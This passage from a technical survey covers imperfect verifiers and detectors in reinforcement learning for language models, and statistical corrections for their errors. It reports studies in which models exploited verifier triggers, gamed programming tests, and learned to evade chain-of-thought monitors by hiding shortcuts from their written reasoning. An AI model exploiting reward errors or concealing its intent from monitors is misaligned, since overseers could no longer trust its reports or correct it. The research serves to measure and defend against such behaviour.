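| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

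Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three patterns:

- **Delay:** accuracy rises more slowly but reaches a similar level. Random errors and systematic false alarms had this effect, although OLMo's 80.0% is well short of the accuracy it reached with a perfect verifier.
- **Plateau:** accuracy rises and then stops too low. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost all responses then earned the same reward, so there was little left to learn from.
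- **Collapse:** accuracy eventually falls, sometimes to almost nothing.

Systematic false alarms did little damage because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every response in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers and J was close to zero. Qwen switched to Chinese and still learned arithmetic, but later than usual.

#### Why the initial error rates did not predict the outcome

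The words "Certainly" and "python" led to different results because the models learned a different habit with each word. Responses that began with "Certainly" still contained mostly correct working, but with "python" the models wrote code they could not run and then gave an arbitrary number.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would receive from a perfect verifier. Suppose 20% of responses are correct. The standard deviation of the reward is then 0.4, so a correct response has an advantage of +2 and a wrong one has −0.5. The conditional advantage is +0.25 if responses with the trigger are correct 30% of the time, and −0.25 if they are correct 10% of the time.

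They then repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases as triggers. Four of these runs show how the outcome varied:

| Trigger phrase | Responses containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

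The first and last phrases were almost equally common at the start, but one run levelled off at 68% and the other collapsed. The last two had nearly the same conditional advantage, but only the more common one did any harm. A rare phrase that goes with wrong answers tends to disappear as the model learns to answer correctly, before the verifier's error has reinforced it much. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, the loss of accuracy follows the product of frequency and conditional advantage. These four runs don't fit that rule, because "to the result" has the largest product but "reason step by" did the most damage.

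A lower error rate can even make the outcome worse. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that the verifier accepted, so that it accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. Final accuracy was lower than with the full range. The one-sided error appears to have pushed the models towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

The starting model also matters. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python" during training, so the error that destroyed the other two models had no effect on it.

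Adding randomness to a systematic error makes it safer. When the verifier accepted wrong responses containing "python" only 50% of the time, the models did not exploit the error and training was only slightly slower than normal. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends on whether responses are really correct, so the verifier's error rate cannot change it. A simpler explanation is that a wrong response containing "python" earned an average reward of only 0.5, so trying to solve the problem earned more once a model was right more than half the time. When the verifier accepted these responses 80% of the time, a model had to be right more than 80% of the time for solving to earn more. Qwen began to collapse, recovered after about 100 steps and reached a lower accuracy than normal.

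Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten also helped, because models that would have plateaued then improved after a delay. Preventing collapse required using it on one step in two. The models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

### Persistent errors that did little measurable harm

Egashira and colleagues designed their errors, and a verifier in ordinary use might not have errors that are so easy to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested errors that already existed in MBPP, a widely used set of short programming tasks. MBPP has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them every time. The study trained one group of models with these tests as the reward and a second group with about 100 stricter tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training tasks, 400 training steps and five random seeds.

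The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks, the models trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower than the others, and the study's upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. On inspection, only about 48% of the programs that had earned reward but failed the stricter tests were wrong. The rest had failed for other reasons, such as a fault in the stricter tests.

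The models did not learn to exploit the errors. Programs that failed the stricter tests made up 14.5% of rewarded responses early in training and 15.2% at the end, and the share did not grow in a run twice as long. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. Similarly, in the worked example where raters had no preference for undetected lies, one in six unflagged outputs was a lie both before and after training.

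The small gap is less reassuring because the models, which had at most 1.5 billion parameters, learned little. Training raised their scores on new MBPP tasks by only 2.3 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a quarter to a third of the gain. In the main group, the stricter tests led to scores 1.6 points higher on the new tasks where the original tests were unreliable, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and did not replicate cleanly in two other model families.

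### What makes an error exploitable

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi reconcile these results by asking whether the model can produce an error's trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Missed detections that the model can exploit this way cause plateaus or collapse. Random errors mostly slow learning, and systematic errors that the model cannot trigger either gradually reduce accuracy or have a limited effect. Within each kind of error, the error rate affects the size of the loss.

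The arithmetic and programming experiments fit this account. At the start of the arithmetic training, ordinary attempts earned a reward about 20% of the time, while responses with the trigger word always earned one. The same word worked on every problem, so each success made the model more likely to use it on the next. MBPP had no such shortcut, because a wrong program that passed one unreliable task's tests was useless for another.

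Flattery and deception are closer to the arithmetic case if the detector misses a particular style, because a model that learns to flatter in that style can use it with every user.

Model-based judges often have exploitable errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi report one study in which 94% of a model's outputs came to consist of a phrase that the judge wrongly approved, and another in which 5 of 10 mathematics training runs collapsed. Models don't always exploit a judge's errors, however. When researchers planted eight biases in a judge, models exploited six after 68 to 478 steps and never found the other two.

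Overall accuracy is still a rough guide. In one surveyed study, judges that were right at most 81% of the time made a model worse, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it.

The evidence behind the survey's conclusion is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi also note that nobody has extended the theory of random errors under GRPO to errors that a model can learn to exploit. The formula for the best policy only partly fills this gap, because it describes where training could end but not whether a model will get there. In the lie-detector experiments, training ended very far from where it could have.

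#### Predicting the outcome before training

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, predicted the outcome more successfully. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program could receive only 124,416 different requests, so the researchers could compute exactly which features of a request had decided the result. This gave them a true score for every explanation while they trained the model with faulty verifiers.

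Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested each verifier on explanations that ranged from faithful to misleading. They recorded its selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. For a yes-or-no label on one good and one bad output, this equals (1 − J)/2, or 12.5% for the detector in the running example. They wrote the explanations to include faults that a model might learn later, whereas an ordinary measurement of J samples only what the model already produces. They also recorded whether each verifier's scores were too high or too low on average.

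The model had a true score of 0.73 before this training. After 150 steps the results were:

| Verifier | Selection error | Verifier's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | same as true score | 0.87 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 50.4% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Checks whether the cited reasons are sufficient | 20.8% | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Checks whether the explanation includes the true reasons | 13.2% | 0.97 | 0.69 |

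The last two verifiers scored responses too highly because neither penalised irrelevant reasons, and the model exploited this. The verifier that checked only the decision gave almost every response full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Random errors weakened learning, but errors that mostly preserved the ranking of explanations did no harm.

The researchers could predict which of these outcomes would occur from the selection error, the direction of the verifier's bias, and how often all responses got the same reward in a short trial run. They could not reliably predict its size. The sufficiency check lowered the true score in all 10 replication runs, and by more than two standard errors in 7 of them, but the size of the drop varied in ways the researchers could not explain.

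A developer could try the same audit on a lie detector by writing examples of the lies a model might learn to tell. The examples would have to closely resemble the model's own outputs, because Hollinsworth and colleagues found many false alarms when a detector had learned from other models' answers.

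## Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often a detector errs can partly correct for the effects of its errors. The error rates usually come from a validation sample, a set of outputs that have both the detector's label and a more trustworthy one, such as the label several careful readers agreed on. The developer compares the two labels to estimate the detector's sensitivity and specificity.

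Estimating sensitivity requires a larger sample when the trait is rare. Estimating a sensitivity of 0.80 to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 flattering responses. Finding that many in a random sample requires about 2,500 responses at a prevalence of 10%, and about 25,000 at 1%. Reading only the flagged responses doesn't help, because sensitivity also depends on the flattery that the detector missed. That missed flattery is rare. At 1% prevalence, only about one in 470 of the responses left unflagged by the detector in the running example is flattering.

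### Estimating how common the trait is

The simplest correction is for prevalence. A detector with false-alarm rate f flags a share p = f + Jπ of all outputs, where π is the true prevalence. Solving for π gives

π = (p − f) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language-model judges. If the detector in the running example flags 12.5% of responses, the estimate is (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 10%. If it flags 4%, the estimate is −1.3%, so false alarms could account for every flag.

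Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the estimate. With N labelled outputs, and a validation sample of m₀ clean and m₁ flattering ones, it is approximately

[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − π)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + π² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

The last term almost disappears when the trait is rare, so the precision then depends on how well the developer knows the specificity. For example, *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* reports that 2.2% of 11,180 Americans called themselves vegetarian, and that these self-reports had a sensitivity of 32% and a specificity of 98%. These figures imply that 0.7% really were vegetarian. But the confidence interval for the specificity runs from 98% to 99%, and at 99% the estimate would be 3.9%.

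For a rare trait, estimating prevalence by reading random responses can take fewer responses than correcting the detector's estimate. At 1% prevalence, estimating π to within half a percentage point takes about 13,000 clean responses in the validation sample with the running detector, but only about 1,500 random responses read directly. Under a condition that Lee and colleagues derive, the running detector's corrected estimate is better than directly reading the same number of responses only when prevalence is between about 12.5% and 67%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

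Prediction-powered inference combines the two approaches. It starts from the trait's prevalence in the validation sample, then adjusts for the difference between the detector's flag rates in that sample and in the full set of outputs. With the best weight on the adjustment and a very large number of outputs labelled by the detector, the detector in the running example cuts the number of responses people must read by 46% when prevalence is 10%, and by 10% when it is 1%.

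The methods differ in what they assume stays the same between the validation sample and the outputs under study. Suppose the developer validated the running detector when 30% of responses were flattering, and training has since reduced this to 10%. The table shows what each method would estimate from the new flag rate:

| Method | What it reuses from the old sample | Estimate if sensitivity is still 0.80 | Estimate if sensitivity has fallen to 0.60 |
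|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| Predictive values | Share of flagged and of unflagged outputs that flatter | 18.2% | 16.6% |
| Difference | Gap between the flag rate and the true prevalence | 15.0% | 13.0% |

Only Rogan–Gladen survives a change in prevalence, which is why Lee and colleagues recommend it. It fails if the detector's error rates differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate:

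| Estimate | Gemma's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made the corrected result worse than the raw one, because the correction divides any mismatch between their error rates by J. A developer takes the same risk by reusing a model's old error rates after training it.

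### Correcting the reward

The same algebra works on single labels. Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 that, if the error rates are known, a learner can transform its loss so that noisy labels give the right answer on average. For a yes-or-no label, the corrected version is

(W − f) / J

With the detector from the running example, the corrected label is 1.267 for a flagged response and −0.067 for an unflagged one. The labels then average 0.80 × 1.267 − 0.20 × 0.067 = 1 for flattering responses and 0.05 × 1.267 − 0.95 × 0.067 = 0 for clean ones, as they would with a perfect detector.

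Correcting the labels increases their variance, which grows as 1/J², where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For a flattering response, the corrected label has a variance of 0.28. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.65, J is 0.25 and the variance is 3.8, so a single label provides very little information.

Two groups applied the correction to reinforcement learning for language models in October 2025. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) call it the backward correction in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They also propose a forward correction, which needs only the rate at which the verifier rejects correct answers, the equivalent of f. One rate can be enough because training only has to push the model in the right direction. If each flagged response gets a reward of −(1 − f) and each unflagged one gets f, clean responses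 average zero and flattering ones average −J, whatever the sensitivity is. This gets the direction right but doesn't restore the penalty to full strength.

Cai and colleagues estimate f during training by using a small language model to recheck some of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10% of rejections was enough. When the verifier wrongly rejected certain answer formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

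El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, mostly used Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. They trained two small models on school arithmetic with artificial errors. The unwanted trait is again a wrong answer:

| Model | Missed detections | False alarms | Uncorrected | Corrected | No label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10% | 20% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 74.3% |
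| Qwen3-0.6B | 30% | 40% | 62.2% | 68.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10% | 20% | 59.8% | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30% | 40% | 50.2% | 54.7% | 65.7% |

With estimated error rates and existing reward models as verifiers, the gains were 2.3 to 6.7 points on arithmetic and 0.1 to 1.5 on programming.

Removing errors may explain less of these gains than it seems to. The training program subtracts the group average, so f cancels, and El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all questions. Their correction under Dr. GRPO therefore multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1/J. A developer could do the same without measuring any errors, by taking larger steps and weakening the KL penalty. The third row of the table supports this reading, because the corrected run beat the run without label errors by more than 5 points. El Mansouri and colleagues attribute the difference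 to regularisation, but a stronger reward relative to the KL penalty would explain it too.

As they point out, ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the plain correction. They instead divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had. This changes training because the estimate varies from group to group, but it also amplifies single mistakes. If the running detector wrongly flags one of eight clean responses, that response's advantage goes from −2.6 to −3.4.

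In the GRPO results, runs with no correction and runs with only the plain correction should have scored the same, but chance made them differ by 0.3, 0.8 and 3.7 points in three comparisons. The full correction gained 2.2 to 2.8 points over no correction, so these gains could also be partly due to chance.

A correction that uses one J for all questions cannot fix errors concentrated on some of them. When Zhu and Kang trained on wrong answer keys, J was negative on the affected questions, so dividing by a positive average J would push the model harder in the wrong direction on them. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on such labels even with the true error rates, and that nobody has tested either correction on exploitable errors.

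The validation sample can also be unrepresentative. El Mansouri and colleagues made half of their sample by altering numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to correct programs. A verifier may catch these mistakes more or less often than the ones a model makes by itself.

### Correcting a reward model that adjusts for the label

A reward model that uses the label as a covariate needs a different correction, because error in the label then leaves residual confounding. Regression calibration replaces the label with the best estimate of the trait given the label and the other covariates.

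In the earlier example with 10,000 responses, the method replaces the labels 1 and 0 with four probabilities of flattery: 78% for flagged warm responses, 25% for flagged plain ones, 4.4% for unflagged warm ones and 0.4% for unflagged plain ones. Average approval in each group is exactly 0.30 times its probability of flattery, so the regression gives warmth its true value of zero, rather than the 0.027 it gave with the raw labels. The developer needs a validation sample with enough responses in each of the four groups. The method also works when the detector responds to warmth itself, because the four probabilities already reflect this.

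To correct for error in a trait measured on a scale, the developer needs the variance of the error. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* lists repeated measurements of the same item, external data and expert knowledge as sources for an estimate. Two independent raters per response are enough, because half the variance of the difference between their scores equals the error variance.

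Simulation-extrapolation reaches a similar result by deliberately adding more random error to the label. The added error usually has 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the original error variance, and the analyst refits the model about 100 times at each level. The analyst then fits a curve relating the average estimates to the amount of error and extends it back to zero error.

Suppose warmth is worth 0.30, flattery is worth 0.25, their correlation is 0.6 and the flattery label has a reliability of 0.80. Adjusting for the label then gives warmth an estimated value of 0.342. With the four levels of added error, the estimate rises to 0.355, 0.366, 0.374 and 0.381. A quadratic curve fitted to all five estimates gives 0.310 at zero error, which removes about three quarters of the bias. *Does Timing Matter?* notes that the method works with almost any model but depends on a good estimate of the error variance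 and the right model of the error. If the detector responds to warmth, the error model is wrong, because the method adds only pure noise.

Neither method fixes a reward model that takes the whole text as input. The calibrated probability of flattery is then a function of the text, so the model cannot separate it from the rest of its input.

Errors in measuring a confounder sometimes need no correction. *Quantitative Bias Analysis for a Misclassified Confounder* (Nab, Groenwold and colleagues, 2020) describes a doctor who chooses a treatment from a patient's incomplete record. The treatment depends on the record as written, errors included, so adjusting for the record is enough. Similarly, if a developer's software tones down the warmth of every flagged response, and nothing else links warmth to flattery, the raw label is the right variable to adjust for.

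### Using two detectors instead of a validation sample

A second detector can replace the validation sample if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose two raters score each response for flattery, with W₁ = T + E₁ and W₂ = T + E₂. Their errors are unrelated, so the covariance between the two scores is the variance of T, and

Cov(W₂, Y) / Cov(W₁, W₂) = b

where b is the true effect of flattery on approval. Economists call W₂ an instrument for W₁. With a true variance of 2, a noise variance of 1 and a true slope of 0.30, the ratio is 0.60 / 2 = 0.30, while a regression on one rater's scores gives 0.20.

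With yes-or-no labels, the ratio is too high because the error in such a label depends on the truth. The ratio equals b divided by the first detector's J. For the running detector at 10% prevalence, the ratio is 0.40 and the simple comparison of flagged and unflagged responses gives 0.19, so the true value of 0.30 lies between the two estimates.

Two detectors can also remove confounding without anybody knowing their error rates. Take the same 10,000 warm and plain responses, and two detectors, A and B, that both have the running error rates but err independently:

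| Responses | Share that B flags | Approval due to flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, flagged by A | 63.4% | 0.234 |
| Warm, not flagged by A | 8.3% | 0.013 |
| Plain, flagged by A | 23.5% | 0.074 |
| Plain, not flagged by A | 5.3% | 0.001 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Among warm responses, draw a line through the two points that relate approval to B's flag rate. Do the same for plain responses.
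2. Read both lines at B's flag rate for all responses together, which is 12.5%.
3. Subtract one result from the other. Here both are 0.030, so warmth has no effect, which is correct.

Kuroki and Pearl showed in 2014 that two such proxies can identify a causal effect, and Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen extended the result in 2018 to cases where the error rates cannot be worked out. In this example, B's errors must not depend on warmth, though A's may. A's label must also be unrelated to approval, given flattery and warmth.

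#### Shared errors

This correction depends on the two detectors making independent mistakes. If B makes the same mistakes as A, the three steps give warmth a value of 0.030, which is no better than adjusting for one label. Methods that infer error rates from agreement among three or more detectors have the same weakness. If three detectors all miss the same subtle flattery and raise the same false alarms, they always agree, so these methods would estimate their error rates as zero.

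Language-model judges share many mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula that gave 1.7 independent answers in Xin's study of verifiers, the nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise this above 2.6.

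All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. For simulated judges with the same error rates but independent errors, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time, and better ways of combining the real judges' votes closed at most 11% of this gap. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the pattern was similar on a test of preferences between chatbot responses.

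Judges from different companies can still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together gave only as much information as 1.4 independent judges. The errors of a frontier model and a small open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07.

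This suggests choosing different judges for different purposes. On that benchmark, a majority vote of the three frontier models was the most accurate, at 93.3% correct compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven. For a developer who wants an instrument, a frontier judge paired with a small model is the better choice, even though the small model is often wrong, because independent errors matter more here than accuracy. The small model's errors still make the estimate less precise, so this pairing needs more data.

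### Reporting a range when the error rates are uncertain

Without a validation sample or independent detectors, a developer can still test how much the result depends on the unknown error rates. Epidemiologists call this quantitative bias analysis. The analyst chooses plausible ranges for sensitivity and specificity, draws many pairs of values from them, corrects the result with each pair and reports the spread of the corrected results.

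Nab and colleagues estimated how much misreported weight could bias a comparison of two kinds of blood pressure drug. Diuretics appeared to lower systolic pressure by 3.52 points more than beta blockers, after adjustment for whether patients reported being overweight. They let the sensitivity and specificity of these reports vary between 0.90 and 0.98. The resulting bias averaged −0.31 points, with half the values between −0.40 and −0.20. Misreported weight could therefore explain only about a tenth of the difference between the drugs.

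The range can be much wider for a language model. Suppose a detector flags 12.5% of responses, and the developer believes its sensitivity is between 0.70 and 0.90 and its specificity between 0.92 and 0.98. The true prevalence could then be anywhere from 5.5% to 15.4%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, so a developer with a small budget should spend it on reading clean responses. The flag rate also rules out some specificities. If the detector flags only 5.75% of responses, its specificity cannot be 0.92, because it would then flag 8% of responses even if none had the trait.

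Johnson and colleagues warned in 2014 that a bias analysis can mislead if the analyst wrongly assumes that error is nondifferential, or wrongly assumes that it is differential. Suppose that flattery makes up 10% of both liked and disliked responses. The classifier that catches 70% of the flattery users liked and 90% of the flattery they disliked then flags 11.5% of liked responses and 13.5% of disliked ones. A developer who corrects both figures using the average sensitivity of 80% gets 8.7% and 11.3%. The true difference is zero, but the correction increases the estimated difference from 2.0 points to 2.7.

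### When label errors depend on what is being compared

Economists now often face this problem because they use machine learning to measure outcomes that nobody has recorded. *Remote Control* (Gordon, Ayers and colleagues, 2025) discusses forest cover estimated from satellite images. If a programme gives farmers money and they plant irrigated crops that look like forest from above, the programme will appear to have saved trees. A randomised trial doesn't prevent this, because the treatment causes the error. An instrumental variable doesn't solve it either, because the error is in the outcome.

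The bias in an estimated effect is Cov(error, X) / Var(X), where X is the treatment. A researcher with some correctly labelled examples can estimate this bias by regressing the label's error on X, then subtract it from the estimated effect.

X can record whether a response came from the model before or after training. Suppose 10% of responses flatter the user both before and after training, but the detector's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The flag rate then drops from 12.5% to 10.5%, which looks like a 2-point improvement. In a validation sample from each version, the flag rate exceeds the true prevalence by 2.5 points before training and 0.5 points after. Subtracting this 2-point change in error from the apparent improvement leaves zero. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction with old error rates, this method does not assume that the detector works equally well on both versions.

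Gordon and colleagues also train the measuring model to avoid such errors. A second model is trained to predict the treatment from the first model's errors, and training penalizes the first model when those predictions improve. They applied this method to an earlier study that found small-scale gold mining causes deforestation in Africa. After the correction, they could no longer rule out that mining has no effect, even though their confidence intervals were 19% narrower than those from the simpler correction.

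### What revalidation can repair during training

All corrections that use the detector during reinforcement learning become outdated when the model shifts towards outputs that the detector misses. In the earlier example with fixed errors, 17% of outputs were still lies after training with a large penalty, but the detector flagged no outputs, so the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the lie rate with the original sensitivity of 0.80 is 0 / 0.80 = 0.

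The developer cannot discover this from the training records. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They compare a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so the rewards, updates and logs are also the same. No monitor that uses only these records can distinguish the two cases, and no correction based on them is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers.

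Revalidation on the current model's outputs restores the prevalence estimates and, as long as J is still well above zero, lets the developer rescale the penalty. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a verifier's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. That is not often enough for a developer who wants to intervene, because one of the verifiers that Egashira and colleagues tested was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50.

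Rescaling stops helping when the detector never catches the remaining outputs with the trait. In the fixed-error example, a penalty of five times the KL strength reduces sensitivity to 2.6%. Dividing by the new J would multiply the penalty by 38, but the increase would affect only the few lies that the detector still catches.

At that point the developer needs to use the verdicts from the validation sample as a separate training signal. Moya and colleagues audit accepted answers to check whether they are really correct, then use the results to push the model away from accepted errors and towards correct answers. This correction works at the current policy if it outweighs the verifier's reward for errors. In their language-model experiment, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the trend with only some of the answers audited.

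A reward model corrected before reinforcement learning is less vulnerable to detector evasion, because the detector is not used during that training. The value that raters place on warmth does not change if the policy learns to evade a flattery detector. The policy can still find other responses that the reward model scores too highly.

Checking for evasion takes far fewer readings than measuring sensitivity precisely. At 10% prevalence, 2.3% of the responses the detector leaves unflagged are flattering, so a random sample of 300 unflagged responses should contain about 7 flattering ones. If training has raised the share to 17%, a sample of that size should contain about 51. Finding none would put the share below about 1%, with 95% confidence, provided the readers can recognise the flattery the detector misses.

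## Testing whether the trait has gone

The simplest way to check whether training has removed a trait is to run the same detector on the model before and after training and compare the flag rates. This works only if the detector's error rates are the same for both versions, and training against the detector tends to change them.

Suppose 10% of responses flattered before training, so the running detector flagged 12.5% of them. After training it flags 6%. The prevalence that this implies depends on the detector's error rates on the new version:

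| Sensitivity after training | Specificity after training | Implied prevalence of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.3% |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 4.0% |
| 0.30 | 0.97 | 11.1% |

With the original error rates, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is 0.01 / 0.75 = 1.3%. If sensitivity has fallen to 0.30, J is 0.25 and the estimate triples to 4%. If specificity has also risen to 0.97, flattery is more common than it was before training, even though the flag rate has halved. A rise in specificity is plausible because a penalty on flags also discourages clean responses that set off the detector.

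Reading the flagged responses would hardly help to tell a flattery rate of 1.3% from one of 4%, because about 18% of them flatter in the first case and 20% in the second. The unflagged responses are more useful, since 0.3% of them flatter in the first case and 3.0% in the second. A random sample of 300 of them should contain about one flattering response in the first case and nine in the second.

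Flag rates can even move in the opposite direction to the trait. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a small Qwen model to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its chain of thought. They then tried to make its reasoning informative again, with two versions of a further training stage. Hidden tests showed which programs cheated, so they could measure the same monitor's error rates on each model. The last column follows from the others:

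| Model | Programs that cheat | Programs that solve the task | Sensitivity | False alarms | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Repaired, full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 12.8% |
| Repaired, without a limit on changes to answers | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 23.8% |

The full method cut cheating by more than two thirds, but the flag rate rose eightfold. A developer who compared only flag rates would have kept the worst of the three models. J was slightly negative on that model because the monitor flagged cheating programs about half as often as programs that did not cheat.

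### Training on written reasoning

Monitors that read the chain of thought are useful because a model that is about to cheat often writes down its plan. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when such a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. The model learned to cheat without making this obvious in its chain of thought.

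A 2026 essay, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (CoT means chain of thought), relays an objection from Josh Levy. The monitor used by Baker and colleagues could read the model's reasoning but not its code edits, so the model could still cheat in the code if it hid its intent. If the monitor had seen both, solving the task honestly might have been easier to learn. Baker and colleagues had left out the edits on purpose, to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning.

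#### Evidence from the Gemini 4 Argon report

Similar evidence comes from a passage in Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google used an existing small run, which did not contribute to any production model, to estimate the effect of training on written reasoning. The unwanted trait was taking shortcuts, meaning earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

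The report gives three figures, and each measures something different:

- The frequency of words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took silently, without mentioning them in its reasoning, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The last figure, 36.4%, is the silent share of the model's shortcuts, not of all its attempts. It also doesn't show whether the total number of shortcuts rose or fell. Of every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were open. If the total grew as fast as the solution features did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, with 46 silent and 80 open. If the number of open shortcuts instead fell as fast as the vocabulary did, 35 of them remained and the total fell to about 54, of which 20 were silent.

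The first estimate is more credible because it uses the solutions themselves, while the training acted directly on the wording of the reasoning. The model could still have mentioned most of its shortcuts in fewer or different words. But the number of silent shortcuts roughly doubled or quadrupled, depending on the assumption.

The run also shows how a before-and-after comparison can go wrong. Suppose a monitor read only the reasoning, caught every open shortcut and raised no false alarms. Its sensitivity would have fallen from 0.89 to 0.64. Under the first estimate, its flags would have fallen by 10% even though shortcuts increased by 26%.

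Google compared this run with a similar one in which the reasoning was not used to compute the reward. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change in wording. The comparison is weaker evidence about the cause of the 26% rise, because models often take more shortcuts as reinforcement learning goes on, even without such pressure.

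#### When a reward on reasoning hides the trait

Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a way to predict such effects in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*. They split the reward into a term that depends on the output and a term that depends on the chain of thought, and classify the pair before training starts:

- The terms are in conflict if the reasoning that earns the second reward makes the first harder to earn. They predict that training will then make the reasoning less useful to a monitor.
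- Orthogonal terms do not affect each other, and should leave the reasoning as useful as before.
- Aligned terms support each other, and should make it more useful.

In their experiments, conflicting reward terms made the reasoning less useful to a monitor and were also difficult to optimise. The run in Google's report seems to fit this category. If taking shortcuts in the output increased the reward and writing about them reduced it, the model could get the most reward by taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

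The repair method that helped the monitor in the programming experiment rewards the model for its reasoning. The model writes several chains of thought and answers for each prompt, and a chain of thought earns more reward if it makes its own answer more predictable than the other chains do. The method also limits how much training can change which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, so that the model cannot easily invent a private code. It uses no labels or monitor verdicts, so training does not favour reasoning that fools a monitor.

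A reward unrelated to misconduct can still make a model's reasoning less informative to a monitor. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly. Another language model rated the completeness and readability of that reasoning from 0 to 4. After 200 training steps, the average rating on a set of difficult science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. Their repair method recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

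#### Leaving the reasoning alone

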